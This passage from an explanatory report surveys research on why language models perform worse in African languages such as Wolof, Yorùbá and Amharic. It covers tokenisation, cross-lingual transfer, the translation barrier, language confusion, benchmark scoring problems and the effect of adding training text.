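*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with scores on multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages, using ten models and five subjects. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, scores tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word, and 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But languages with little text online tend to get both poor tokenisation and a poorly trained model, and Lundin and colleagues say they did not separate the two.

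Somide found no correlation between tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 59% in Amharic, which had by far the highest ratio, and 37% in Wolof, which had one of the lowest. It averaged 74% in Swahili, which had almost the same ratio as Wolof. Somide argues that accuracy depends on how much text the model learned from. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure text volume. With 15 languages, it could also have missed a moderate effect of tokens per word.

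The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Lundin and colleagues' study, none of the results for GPT-4o remained statistically significant after the correction, and ten of the 12 that did came from the four smallest models. Splitting words into fragments may harm small models more, though these also tend to be weaker in low-resource languages for other reasons. The tokeniser is unlikely to be the main problem for the groundnut farmer near Kaolack, because asking in Wolof takes only about a fifth more tokens than asking in French with the tokeniser used by GPT-4o and GPT-5.

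To hold text volume constant, researchers have to train many models that differ only in their tokenisers. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, did this with 54 tokenisers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokeniser measurably affected predictions in every language, and tended to matter more where training text was scarcer. In 30 of the 31 languages, a tokeniser built from all 31 did better than one built from the six largest, without measurably worsening predictions in English.

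That is good evidence that better tokenisers help, but their advantage doesn't seem to come from a low premium. A tokeniser that uses fewer tokens for a language lets the model train on more text in a run of fixed length. Meister and colleagues adjusted for this in four ways, and using fewer tokens had a statistically significant link to better predictions in only one.

Giving small languages a larger share of the tokeniser's sample, and so more of its vocabulary, made the model's predictions worse. In one experiment Tamil received the largest share, and predictions worsened more in Tamil than in any other language. This effect was about half as large when training did not repeat any text. Meister and colleagues suspect there was too little Tamil text to train the extra tokens, which would be a milder form of the undertrained-token problem. Tamil and Bengali had the least text in the study,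 so it is uncertain how the results carry over to a language like Wolof, which has far less.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 159 small models in nine languages, including Amharic, using benchmark scores instead of text prediction. Within groups of similar models, average scores with the best and worst tokenisers differed by between 1.7 and 8 points. None of 29 tokeniser measures, including tokens per word, reliably predicted which model would do better. By comparison, Lundin and colleagues found an average gap of 30 points between English and the African languages. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different, but it suggests that the tokeniser accounts for a fairly small part of that gap.

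Lopardo and colleagues had to leave Amharic out of their experiments with 350-million-parameter models, which are tiny by current standards. FineWeb2, the web collection they used, contained less than 5% of the Amharic text they needed.

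## What happens inside a model that has seen little of a language

A language model uses the same *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, for all its languages, so training on English text can improve its answers in Wolof. This *cross-lingual transfer* explains why a model can often make some sense of a language it has seen very little of. Sharing also has a drawback, because languages may compete for the same parameters.

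### How one language helps another

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in *Mix, Don't Tune* by creating an artificial shortage of Arabic. They limited the Arabic to 200 million tokens, which is still about 15 times as much text as Orange's whole Wolof collection. They trained some models on this Arabic alone, repeated many times, and others on the same Arabic mixed with fresh English. For the largest model, with 1.43 billion parameters, the best mixture was about 90% English.

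Adding English improved the models' predictions of Arabic text as much as having two to three times as much Arabic would have. On simple science questions in Arabic, it helped as much as having between two and 13 times as much Arabic, and larger models gained more. Models trained only on Arabic scored about 30% regardless of size, while guessing would score 25%. Adding English raised the largest model's score by about 6 points. Jeha and colleagues conclude that the English text supplied knowledge that the Arabic text lacked. But the test was machine-translated from English, so it probably favoured the kind of knowledge found in English text. Adding English may help less with questions about local topics such as farming in Senegal.

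Some languages help each other more than others. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 38 languages helped or hindered the others when a model learned two at once. Of the 30 languages they present in most detail, 19 had English among their five best partners and 16 had French. Languages from the same family tended to help each other, but a shared script mattered more, probably because languages written in the same script share many tokens. Urdu and Pashto did worse when paired with any other language.

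Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* that language family matters less than people often assume. They trained models on Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the main supporting language. The two worked about equally well until the supporting language made up at least 60% of the text, at which point Russian was slightly better. Using both worked best. A close relative therefore seems most useful when a language has very little text of its own.

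Wolof's closest relatives, such as Serer and Fula, also have little text, so most of the help a model gets with Wolof probably comes from French, which shares its Latin script and has given it many loanwords. Afrikaans, by contrast, has plenty of text and is close to Dutch. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on translation in 31 African languages before giving it any extra training. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 45 for Afrikaans and 2 for Wolof, the lowest score.

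### Why models understand more than they can write

A model needs much more training in a language to write it than to understand it. It can understand a question in Wolof by connecting enough of the words to things it has learned from other languages, and loanwords, place names and context all help. To write an answer, it has to pick a suitable token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more at every step, with the right spelling and grammar, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from.

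Existing models can often interpret poorly supported languages but can't write them reliably. Costa-jussà (2026) calls this a "generation bottleneck" in *Omnilingual MT*, which presents a translation system for more than 1,600 languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found the same pattern in 30 languages that matter in emergencies. Translations from English were consistently worse than translations into English, and quality fell to almost nothing in languages that the models did not officially support. The scores came from comparing strings of letters, which penalises languages without standard spelling, so they may exaggerate the difference.

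Comprehension also suffers when text is scarce, even in recent models. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that the gap with English was generally wider for languages with less digital material. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English (0.489) but the largest gap (0.101, about a fifth of its English score).

The amount of text isn't the only factor. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages, and the models scored higher in several Romance languages than in English, including some with much less text. Transfer is a plausible explanation, since a small Romance language can benefit from text in Spanish, French and Italian.

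### Whether adding languages makes a model worse

A model has a fixed number of parameters, so each added language might leave less room for the others. Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality*, and they disagree about how serious it is. They usually measure it with *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Longpre and colleagues fitted the following equation to the loss in each language:

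L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language concerned. L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. Doubling the number of languages increases the loss caused by the model's limited size (the term with N) by about 8%. It also reduces the loss caused by limited text (the term with D) by about 3%, because the other languages make up for some of the missing text.

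By this equation, a developer expanding a model from 50 languages to 200 without worsening its performance in any of the original 50 would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would need about a third less text, but training would take nearly four times as much computation. The equation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the text, which is far from true of most commercial models.

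How much adding languages harms a model depends partly on its design. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared these with ordinary models. In an ordinary model, going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss in the original 12 by an average of 0.080, even with the same amount of text in each. With 32 experts, the rise was 0.014, or 83% less. Repeating part of the experiment from different random starting points gave reductions of between 66% and 84%.

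However, average performance can recover while many individual languages remain worse off. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the original compute to return the average loss in the original 50 to its earlier level. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. All 50 had recovered at 2.32 times the original compute.

Foroutan and colleagues argue that the number of languages is not the real problem. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages, keeping the amount of English fixed. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. But in natural proportions the smallest languages contribute hardly any text, so adding them is a weak test of whether they use up the model's capacity.

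When Foroutan and colleagues gave small languages a larger share of the training text, the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. This was partly because the other languages then had less text, and the rise was smaller when they kept all of it. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rest to limited capacity and to the noisy text typical of small languages. Dag and colleagues chose their proportions in nearly the same way and also found a trade-off. Both studies suggest that giving a language like Wolof a useful share of the training text involves a trade-off, whatever the cause.

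This trade-off may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meaning only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The study still found a curse of multilinguality in practice, but its size depended on the data, computing power and testing method.

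All the training experiments used models that are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters active per token, and larger models have more capacity. Adding languages seems to do little harm in post-training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that it generally helped or made no difference, and that low-resource languages gained most. The only clear exception was a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a single task.

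Competition is therefore more likely to matter in small models that run on local hardware, like most of those in the Hausa medical study. Two of them had extra medical training, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size. Oladimeji and colleagues suspect that the extra training was in English and narrowed the models' language ability, but they had no access to the training data. For Wolof in the largest commercial chatbots, the shortage of text is probably a bigger problem than competition.

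### The translation barrier

If a model understands more than it can write, some of its wrong answers may have been right at an earlier stage of its computation. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by examining the model's answers at those earlier stages.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one before, and the last layer's output determines the next token. A technique called the *logit lens* converts the numbers from an earlier layer into text as if that layer were the last. The result is often messy but readable.

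Bafna and colleagues used it on two 8-billion-parameter models: Aya-23, which officially supports 23 languages, and Llama 3.1, which supports eight. They asked both models to translate 400 common words, split equally between nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The models translated from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yorùbá, for a total of 108 language pairs. The instructions were always in English.

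The models' earlier layers often produced the right meaning in the wrong language. When a model had to translate the Spanish word for "slow" into Uzbek, an earlier layer gave the Vietnamese word. When the task was to translate the Hindi word for "animal" into Turkish, an earlier layer gave the Korean word with a Turkish plural ending. The models usually switched to the target language in about the last four layers. English was the most common language of these early answers, but it accounted for only 31% of the correct ones in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama 3.1. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages.

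This suggests a process with two steps, in which the model finds the meaning and then expresses it in the target language. *Translation loss* is the number of words a model solves at some earlier layer minus the number it gets right at the end. A word counts as solved if an earlier layer gives a correct translation in any of the languages tested except the one it came from. Dividing by the number of wrong final answers gives the share of failures that come from translation:

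share = (words solved at some layer − words right at the end) / (all words − words right at the end)

Suppose a model is given 100 words to translate. The correct meaning appears at some layer for 70 of them, and the final answer is right for 20. If those 20 are among the 70, the correct meaning had appeared in 50 of the 80 failures, so translation accounts for 62.5% of failures. In the other 30, the correct meaning never appeared. In the experiment, about 92% of right answers had also appeared at an earlier layer, so the assumption holds for most of them.

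Translation accounted for more than half of all failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. The average share depended heavily on the language of the original word:

| Original word in | Aya-23 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72% | 68% |
| Hindi | 60% | 58% |
| Telugu | 18% | 52% |

Neither model officially supports Telugu. The right meaning appeared at some layer of Aya-23 for only 25% of Telugu words, compared with 85% of Spanish ones, so most of its failures in Telugu came from not identifying the word's meaning. The farmer's question and answer are both in Wolof, so a model trained on too little Wolof could fail either to interpret the question or to produce the answer.

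The target language also affected the first step, finding the meaning. Given Spanish words, Aya-23's success rate at this step was 33 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic. Fixing only the last few layers would therefore not make Amharic work as well as English.

The scoring probably exaggerates the translation barrier for the smallest languages. An earlier layer's output counted as correct if it matched a word in any of about 35 languages, while the final answer had to exactly match an entry on a list of accepted translations. These lists came from Google Translate and averaged 12.9 words in Russian, 1.4 in Yorùbá and one in Amharic. A correct synonym in Amharic would often count as a translation failure, and so might a Yorùbá word without its tone marks.

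Bafna and colleagues also tested only single words, and they caution that the result may not hold for longer tasks. They repeated the test on four language pairs with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The larger model found the meaning about as often as the small one and expressed it correctly more often, but translation still accounted for a large share of its failures. The best commercial models are much stronger, and nobody outside the companies can inspect their layers in this way.

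Later studies broadly support the two-step account. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) found that possible answers in different languages separated only in the top layers of the model it examined. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) presents several kinds of evidence that models translate through shared representations of concepts. But the steps are less clearly ordered when models translate whole sentences. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found that models determine the word order of a translation early, so they use at least some of the target language's grammar well before the last layers.

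The translation barrier can explain a wrong answer only if the model has learned the right one. The models tested by Afolabi and colleagues apparently hadn't learned most of the Nigerian statistics they were asked about. The farmer's question could involve both problems. A model may well have learned from English text that a fungus often causes brown spots on groundnut leaves and that an insecticide won't cure it, but be unable to write this in Wolof. It may never have learned, in any language, the right treatment dose for a field near Kaolack.

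### Answers in the wrong language

A common symptom is *language confusion*, in which a whole reply, a sentence or a single word appears in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) studied this in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, using languages with non-Latin scripts. At each step, a model gives every token a probability and picks from the most likely ones. At the points where a token from the wrong language was among the candidates, it was the most likely one 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was in the top three 99% of the time. The model could usually have continued in the right language, though not necessarily with the right word.

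Software can therefore prevent some of these errors by blocking tokens from unwanted languages. This is easy when the languages have different scripts, but it would be much harder to keep French out of a Wolof reply, because the two share an alphabet, many tokens and quite a few words.

*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) measured how often two commercial models wrote in the language requested. For Hausa, Gemini did so 89% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 100%. For Fongbe, a much smaller language spoken mainly in Benin, the rates were 63% for Gemini and 53% for GPT-4o Mini. Gemini wrote in Fongbe every time when the instructions were tightly constrained, but only 12% of the time when asked to write a dialogue. Text that failed the check was most often classified as English, Yorùbá or French, though GlotLID, the tool used to identify the language, may have mislabelled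 some genuine Fongbe.

A model can reply in an unexpected language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model replied in Chinese to a short Hausa question about *dahu*, a millet dish. The study attributes this to the dominance of Chinese among the short questions and answers in the model's training data. Versions trained on example answers replied in Hausa, but with wrong information. Oladimeji and colleagues suggest that the model in their study answered Hausa questions in Swahili because it did not separate African languages well enough.

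Researchers sometimes count these replies as refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* labelled the Chinese reply "refused" and a fluent but wrong Hausa reply "helpful". Azime and colleagues call one of their measures a refusal rate, but it only checks whether a reply is in the prompt's language. A low score could mean that the model refused, misunderstood or answered in English, as it often did for Fongbe, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. Readers who treat such figures as evidence of guardrails could mistake a coverage gap for a restriction.

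*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) distinguishes between the languages a model claims to support, those it can write and those in which it can do useful work. These can differ sharply, so asking a chatbot which languages it supports doesn't establish which ones it can work in.

### Loops, invented words and missing tone marks

Some replies are not usable text in any language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.1 and an older Aya model. In one, the model answered a Yorùbá question about traditional religion by repeating the question three times. In another, it answered a request for an insulting argument about Yorùbá people by repeating a greeting. Loops like these probably start because text that has just appeared is easy to predict, especially when the model has no strong alternative. The greeting was harmless, but it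 should not be credited to a guardrail.

Invented words probably arise in a similar way. A model that splits Wolof words into fragments has to write them one fragment at a time, and if it has seen little Wolof, it may join fragments that look plausible together but don't form a word. In the Hausa medical study, one of the medically trained models produced text that fluent speakers could not identify as any expected language.

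A model can easily lose tone marks because many people leave them out when they type, which makes the training text inconsistent. In Yorùbá, these marks can change the meaning of a word. Africa Briefing's *In Africa, rescuing the languages that Western tech ignores* gives the example of *ogun*, which means "war" but with different marks can be the name of a Nigerian state, the god of iron or the number twenty. A reply without the marks may still be clear from context, but a model that reads an unmarked question has to guess which word the user meant.

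### Mixed languages and the Yorùbá rice example

People who speak several languages often mix them, so a chatbot has to work out which one to answer in. *OLA* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ignoring an instruction, because the user hasn't said which language they want. A farmer who writes in Wolof but uses French words for the pesticide and the disease could easily get an answer in French.

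In the Global Voices article *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Chamisa (2026) reports that a single Yorùbá word in an otherwise English prompt led to partial mistranslations and unrelated replies. The article attributes this finding to research with user-experience practitioners in six African countries but doesn't name the study.

*Decolonizing LLMs* (DeWitt Prat, Ndlovu Lucas and colleagues, 2024) reports a May 2024 survey of 27 user-experience researchers in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania. A single respondent, in Lagos, gave the example of a Yorùbá prompt, *mo fe je iresi?*, which the paper translates as "I want to eat rice". One reply was "you want to eat some iresi?", and others were about Nigerian towns or meals in general.

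That prompt is a whole Yorùbá sentence, not an English one with a Yorùbá word in it. It lacks the tone marks and the dots under letters that standard spelling requires, which may have made it harder to understand. The paper describes the models only as "English-centric", and the best models have improved a lot since 2024. The example shows that this kind of failure happened, but not how often or whether mixing languages caused it. To find out, researchers would need to ask current models the same questions in English, in Yorùbá and in a mixture of the two, with and without the marks.

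## How large the performance gap is, and whether adding text closes it

Azime and colleagues compared how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Google's open model Gemma 3 performed in languages from different world regions. The models did worst in African languages on every task. They identified the topic of a text correctly 60% to 75% of the time in African languages and 85% to 88% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. In reading comprehension, they scored 61% to 77% in the African languages and 87% to 93% in the European ones. Translation scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 24 to 46 for the African languages and from 53 to 66 for the European ones.

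The size of the gap depends on the task. AfroBench-Lite is a set of seven tests in English and 14 African languages, including Wolof. The table gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | Gemma 3, English | Gemma 3, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 |
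| Identifying the topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| Exam knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 33.1 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 52.6 |

GPT-4.1's scores dropped slightly on the first two tasks, where it only had to pick a label. They dropped most in translation, which fits the earlier evidence that models understand more than they can write. The two models scored almost the same in English but 14 points apart in African languages, so an English score is a poor guide to how well a model will do in Hausa.

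The gap also varies widely between African languages. Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested GPT-4o in 11 African languages and found an average gap with English of 12 to 20 points, depending on the test. In reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-4o scored 94% in Afrikaans, almost the same as in English, and 38% in Bambara.

### Low scores that come from the test

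Some scores are implausible as measures of ability. On the AfroBench-Lite knowledge test, a Llama 4 model from Meta scored 11.2 in English and averaged 15.8 in African languages. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25. The same model scored 97.6 in English mathematics, the highest in the comparison. The scoring software probably couldn't read the format of its knowledge test answers and marked correct ones wrong. In reading comprehension, the model scored 25.0 in English and 24.6 in African languages, about what it would get by choosing the same letter every time. Excluding the knowledge and reading tests widens the gap between its English and African-language averages from 12 points to 17.

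GPT-4.1's reading scores look doubtful too. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 in English, while Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, scored 93.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.0 in English on AfroBench-Lite but at least 87% for western, northern and southern Europe in the regional comparison, which used the same reading test. If a scoring fault lowered the English results more than the African ones, the table understates GPT-4.1's gap in reading.

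A score near chance is also hard to interpret. Alhanai and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a test with two answer choices per question, and it scored between 50.4% and 51.0% in all 11 African languages. Random guessing would probably have scattered the scores more widely, so the model seems to have given the same answer to nearly every question. If so, the scores don't show whether it had no ability in these languages or had a little but couldn't apply it to the test.

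Showing a model a few solved examples can help distinguish these cases. *AfrIFact*, which tests fact-checking, found that many models did little better than chance without examples, and that examples raised scores by up to 43 points. A few examples can't teach a model much Yorùbá, so most of that improvement must have come from understanding the task. One of the models that gained most had not been trained to follow instructions.

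### Where newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer models have closed much of the gap on exams. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives scores on a translated general-knowledge exam as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yorùbá, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. In a 2025 version of the page, the highest Yorùbá figure was 78.9%, for Claude Opus 4, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached only 46.1%. The two versions used different translations of the exam, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

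These percentages cover only two African languages, both of which have far more text than Wolof. The 2026 figures also come from models set to reason for as long as they can, a setting many users won't pay for. They leave out questions that the models didn't answer or a safety filter blocked, but these were never more than 1.7% of the total.

A model can get a near-perfect exam score and still write Yorùbá less well than English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that multilingual exams mostly measure reasoning and memory for facts. They compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on an English one, but almost no relation to users' ratings of the models' answers in other languages. The models also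 did most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English passages through four languages in turn and back into English. Another AI model compared the result with the original and deducted points for errors, including 25 for each critical error. A passage needed at least 80 out of 100 to pass, so a single critical error was enough to fail it. The African chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. The table shows the percentage of passages that passed.

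| Model | Three high-resource chains, average | African chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 89.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B, with reasoning) | 89.5 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5 (with reasoning) | 89.8 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2 (with reasoning) | 84.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 72.7 | 2.0 |

Google's open models improved from 2% to 60% in one generation, so progress isn't confined to exams. But models that were almost equal in high-resource languages differed enormously in the African chain. One weak language is enough to spoil the whole chain, so a model could handle Swahili and Hausa well and still fail nearly every passage because of Amharic. Skorobogat and colleagues also checked the link with user ratings in only seven languages, such as French and Japanese, so it remains untested for African languages.

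Progress has been slower in languages with even less text. On a South American chain that included Quechua and Guarani, Gemini 3 Flash passed 40% of passages and Gemma 4 only 4%. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of models on a task where guessing would score 50%. Gemma 4 reached 98.9% in the best-resourced languages, but every model scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with the least text. Models also did worse after post-training, the stage that makes a chatbot useful, especially in languages with less text.

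Wolof is still among the languages that models handle worst in recent tests. *AfrIFact* found that most models scored lower in Wolof, Twi and Yorùbá than in other languages, although GPT-5.2 did much better than the other models overall.

### Whether more text goes with higher scores

Azime and colleagues compared how much text 14 African languages have in FineWeb2 with how well GPT-4o scores in each language relative to English. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.85 for identifying topics and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, while Wolof was among the weakest.

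These figures are imprecise because they cover only 14 languages. By a standard approximation, the true correlation behind the 0.64 could be between about 0.2 and 0.9. FineWeb2 is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

Other differences between languages, such as script, could produce or hide part of the correlation. Gemini 2.0 did well at identifying topics in Amharic but badly at translation, and Azime and colleagues suspect that its tokeniser handles the script poorly. The scoring method may also be partly responsible, because it counts matching strings of characters. An Ethiopic character stands for a whole syllable, so if the vowel is wrong, the consonant is counted as wrong too. In *The African Languages Lab*, Amharic translations scored 28.7 by character matching, below the average for 31 languages, but came third on a measure of meaning.

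Having close relatives also helps a language. GPT-4o scored higher in Xhosa and Shona than in Amharic on four of the five tests that Alhanai and colleagues used, and tied or nearly tied on the other. Yet Xhosa and Shona each have only about a quarter as much text as Amharic in *AfriqueLLM*'s collection, though that count somewhat exaggerates Amharic's lead because Amharic takes more tokens to write. A model can learn something about Xhosa and Shona from other Bantu languages, such as Swahili and Zulu. Amharic has few well-documented relatives apart from Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts.

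Most of the tests are translations from English, and the translations contain mistakes. Azime and colleagues attribute Gemini 2.0's low translation score in Yorùbá to known problems with the test. Alhanai and colleagues had freelancers' translations of a reasoning test checked, and the checkers changed 5% of the questions in Sesotho and 65% in Shona. A model can lose points because a question is badly worded, which is more likely in languages where experienced translators are hard to find.

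Translated questions can also be culturally foreign. One asked which of two women would buy a ticket to a jazz concert, given that they disagreed about a dance track called "Sandstorm". Alhanai and colleagues asked native speakers whether each question would seem strange, incoherent or disrespectful in ordinary conversation, and the speakers judged that about a fifth would or might. GPT-4o scored an average of 3 points higher on the other questions, after adjusting for how hard the same questions were in English. Removing the odd questions would therefore raise its average in African languages by less than one point, so they explain very little of its 19-point gap with English on this test.

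### What happens when researchers add text

Experiments that train an existing model on more text give stronger evidence, because researchers can compare the same model before and after. The usual method is *continued pretraining*, in which a finished model is trained further to predict the next token, using a new collection of text.

*AfriqueLLM* reports the most convincing result. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on text in 20 African languages, code and mathematics. Its average score stayed at 32 in five languages they had left out (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof). When they trained another version with 30 more languages, including those five, the average in the five rose to 48.6, while the average in the original 20 stayed at 58.3. The extra languages were the main difference between the two versions, so the new text almost certainly caused the improvement.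 Translation scores in the five languages improved most, from 24 to 56, while exam knowledge scores rose only from 33 to 38.

Cross-lingual transfer was also limited. Training on 20 African languages barely improved performance on the five that were left out, even though two of those five, Luganda and Lingala, are related to several of the 20.

More text doesn't improve every ability. When researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 further on ordinary text alone, its translation score in African languages rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its exam knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. Web text in these languages covers a narrow range of subjects, so a model can learn to write Hausa from it without learning much else. When the researchers added two billion tokens of code and mathematics, and a smaller amount of machine-translated text on subjects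 such as health and science, the mathematics score reached 30.9, but exam knowledge only returned to its original level.

The results also depend heavily on the model. All the main *AfriqueLLM* models were trained on the same text mixture, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gained only 4 points overall, partly because it started higher. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had almost no official support for African languages, yet it rose from 40.3 to 63.6 and overtook a Gemma 3 model nearly twice its size. Without translation, its gap with English shrank from about 40 points to about 16, though a small part of that came from its English score falling from 83.4 to 79.9. The English score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama fell further, from 68.1 to 60.6.

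Further training may not improve very small models on harder tasks. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama's average mathematics score went from 2.2% to 2.1% after further training in African languages.

#### Text from outside the web

A fairly small collection of text can improve translation. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the organisation Sunbird AI built for about 40 Ugandan languages. Its researchers scanned out-of-print books and school texts, transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, and added dictionaries, Bible translations and web pages. They collected about 750 million characters, an average of less than 20 million per language, which is roughly a few dozen novels. Continued pretraining of the larger model took only about eight hours on eight high-end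 chips, so collecting the text was probably much harder than training on it.

In 24 of 31 Ugandan languages, Sunflower translated better than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other systems tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the larger Sunflower model averaged 0.40, compared with 0.19 for a Qwen 3 model of the same size without the Ugandan training. Sunflower also handled some questions that ChatGPT misinterpreted. For example, when asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, Sunflower explained where to go, while ChatGPT treated it as a question about the distance between two places.

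Sunflower's knowledge improved less. On exam questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the larger Sunflower model scored 41.7%, compared with 28.2% for Qwen 3 and 64.8% for GPT-4o. Volunteers found that it didn't understand slang, sometimes answered questions about things that don't exist, and could reply in Acholi to a question in Dopadhola, a language with less training text. The researchers had also given it example conversations and trained it to avoid loops and false statements, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the added text.

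The African Languages Lab worked on a larger scale, gathering 19 billion tokens of text and 12,628 hours of speech in 40 African languages. It trained one-billion-parameter Llama models on pairs of matching sentences to translate from English. The average character-matching score across 31 languages rose from 8 to 32 out of 100. Swahili rose from 9 to 72, close to Google Translate, but Wolof rose only from 2 to 12, and Fon fell slightly. Google Translate was usually better in the 22 languages it also covered.

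Some of this improvement came from learning the task. Before training, the models' output needed an average of 646 corrections per 100 words of the reference translation. A rate that high is only possible if the replies were several times too long, so learning to stop after the translation would alone have raised the scores.

The study also reports that languages with more than a billion tokens scored 45.7 on average, and those with fewer than 100 million scored 24.3. However, its figures for individual languages give an average of about 38 for the first group. Sesotho scored 62 with 275 million tokens, while Yorùbá scored 31 with 2.4 billion. The token counts are a weak test of how much the training data mattered, because they measure ordinary text and the models learned from sentence pairs.

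#### Small sets of questions

Alhanai and colleagues added much less text. They *fine-tuned* the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (trained it further on a small set of examples) using translated test questions in one language at a time. Scores rose by an average of 5.6 points in that language and 2.9 points in other African languages. The best results came from 200 questions on college medicine, which raised scores on a separate test of clinical knowledge by 17.4 points. But the same questions raised scores on the two-answer reasoning test by only 1.2 points, and the fine-tuned model still didn't outperform GPT-4o.

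Two hundred questions are far too few to teach a model Bambara or Tsonga. More likely, the model learned how to answer this kind of question, or how to use medical knowledge it already had from English. A gain from fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that missing text was the original problem.

The choice of questions mattered more than doubling their number. Alhanai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how useful each medical question would be for the clinical test. The top third raised scores by 5.4 points more than the bottom third, while doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 added 2.3 points. An organisation that can afford to translate only a few hundred examples into Wolof may do better to choose ones close to what farmers ask.

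## Wrong and one-sided answers about places, even in English

Asking in English removes most of the language difficulties, but chatbots can still give poor answers about Senegal or Malawi. Some answers contain errors that anyone can check, such as a false fertility rate. Others contain no false statement but show a place from one point of view, for instance by describing a country mainly through its wars. Researchers test these problems differently, because a judgement has no right answer to compare with. (Refusals and softened answers about governments are a separate problem, since they may come from rules or censored text.)

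### Why models get rare facts wrong

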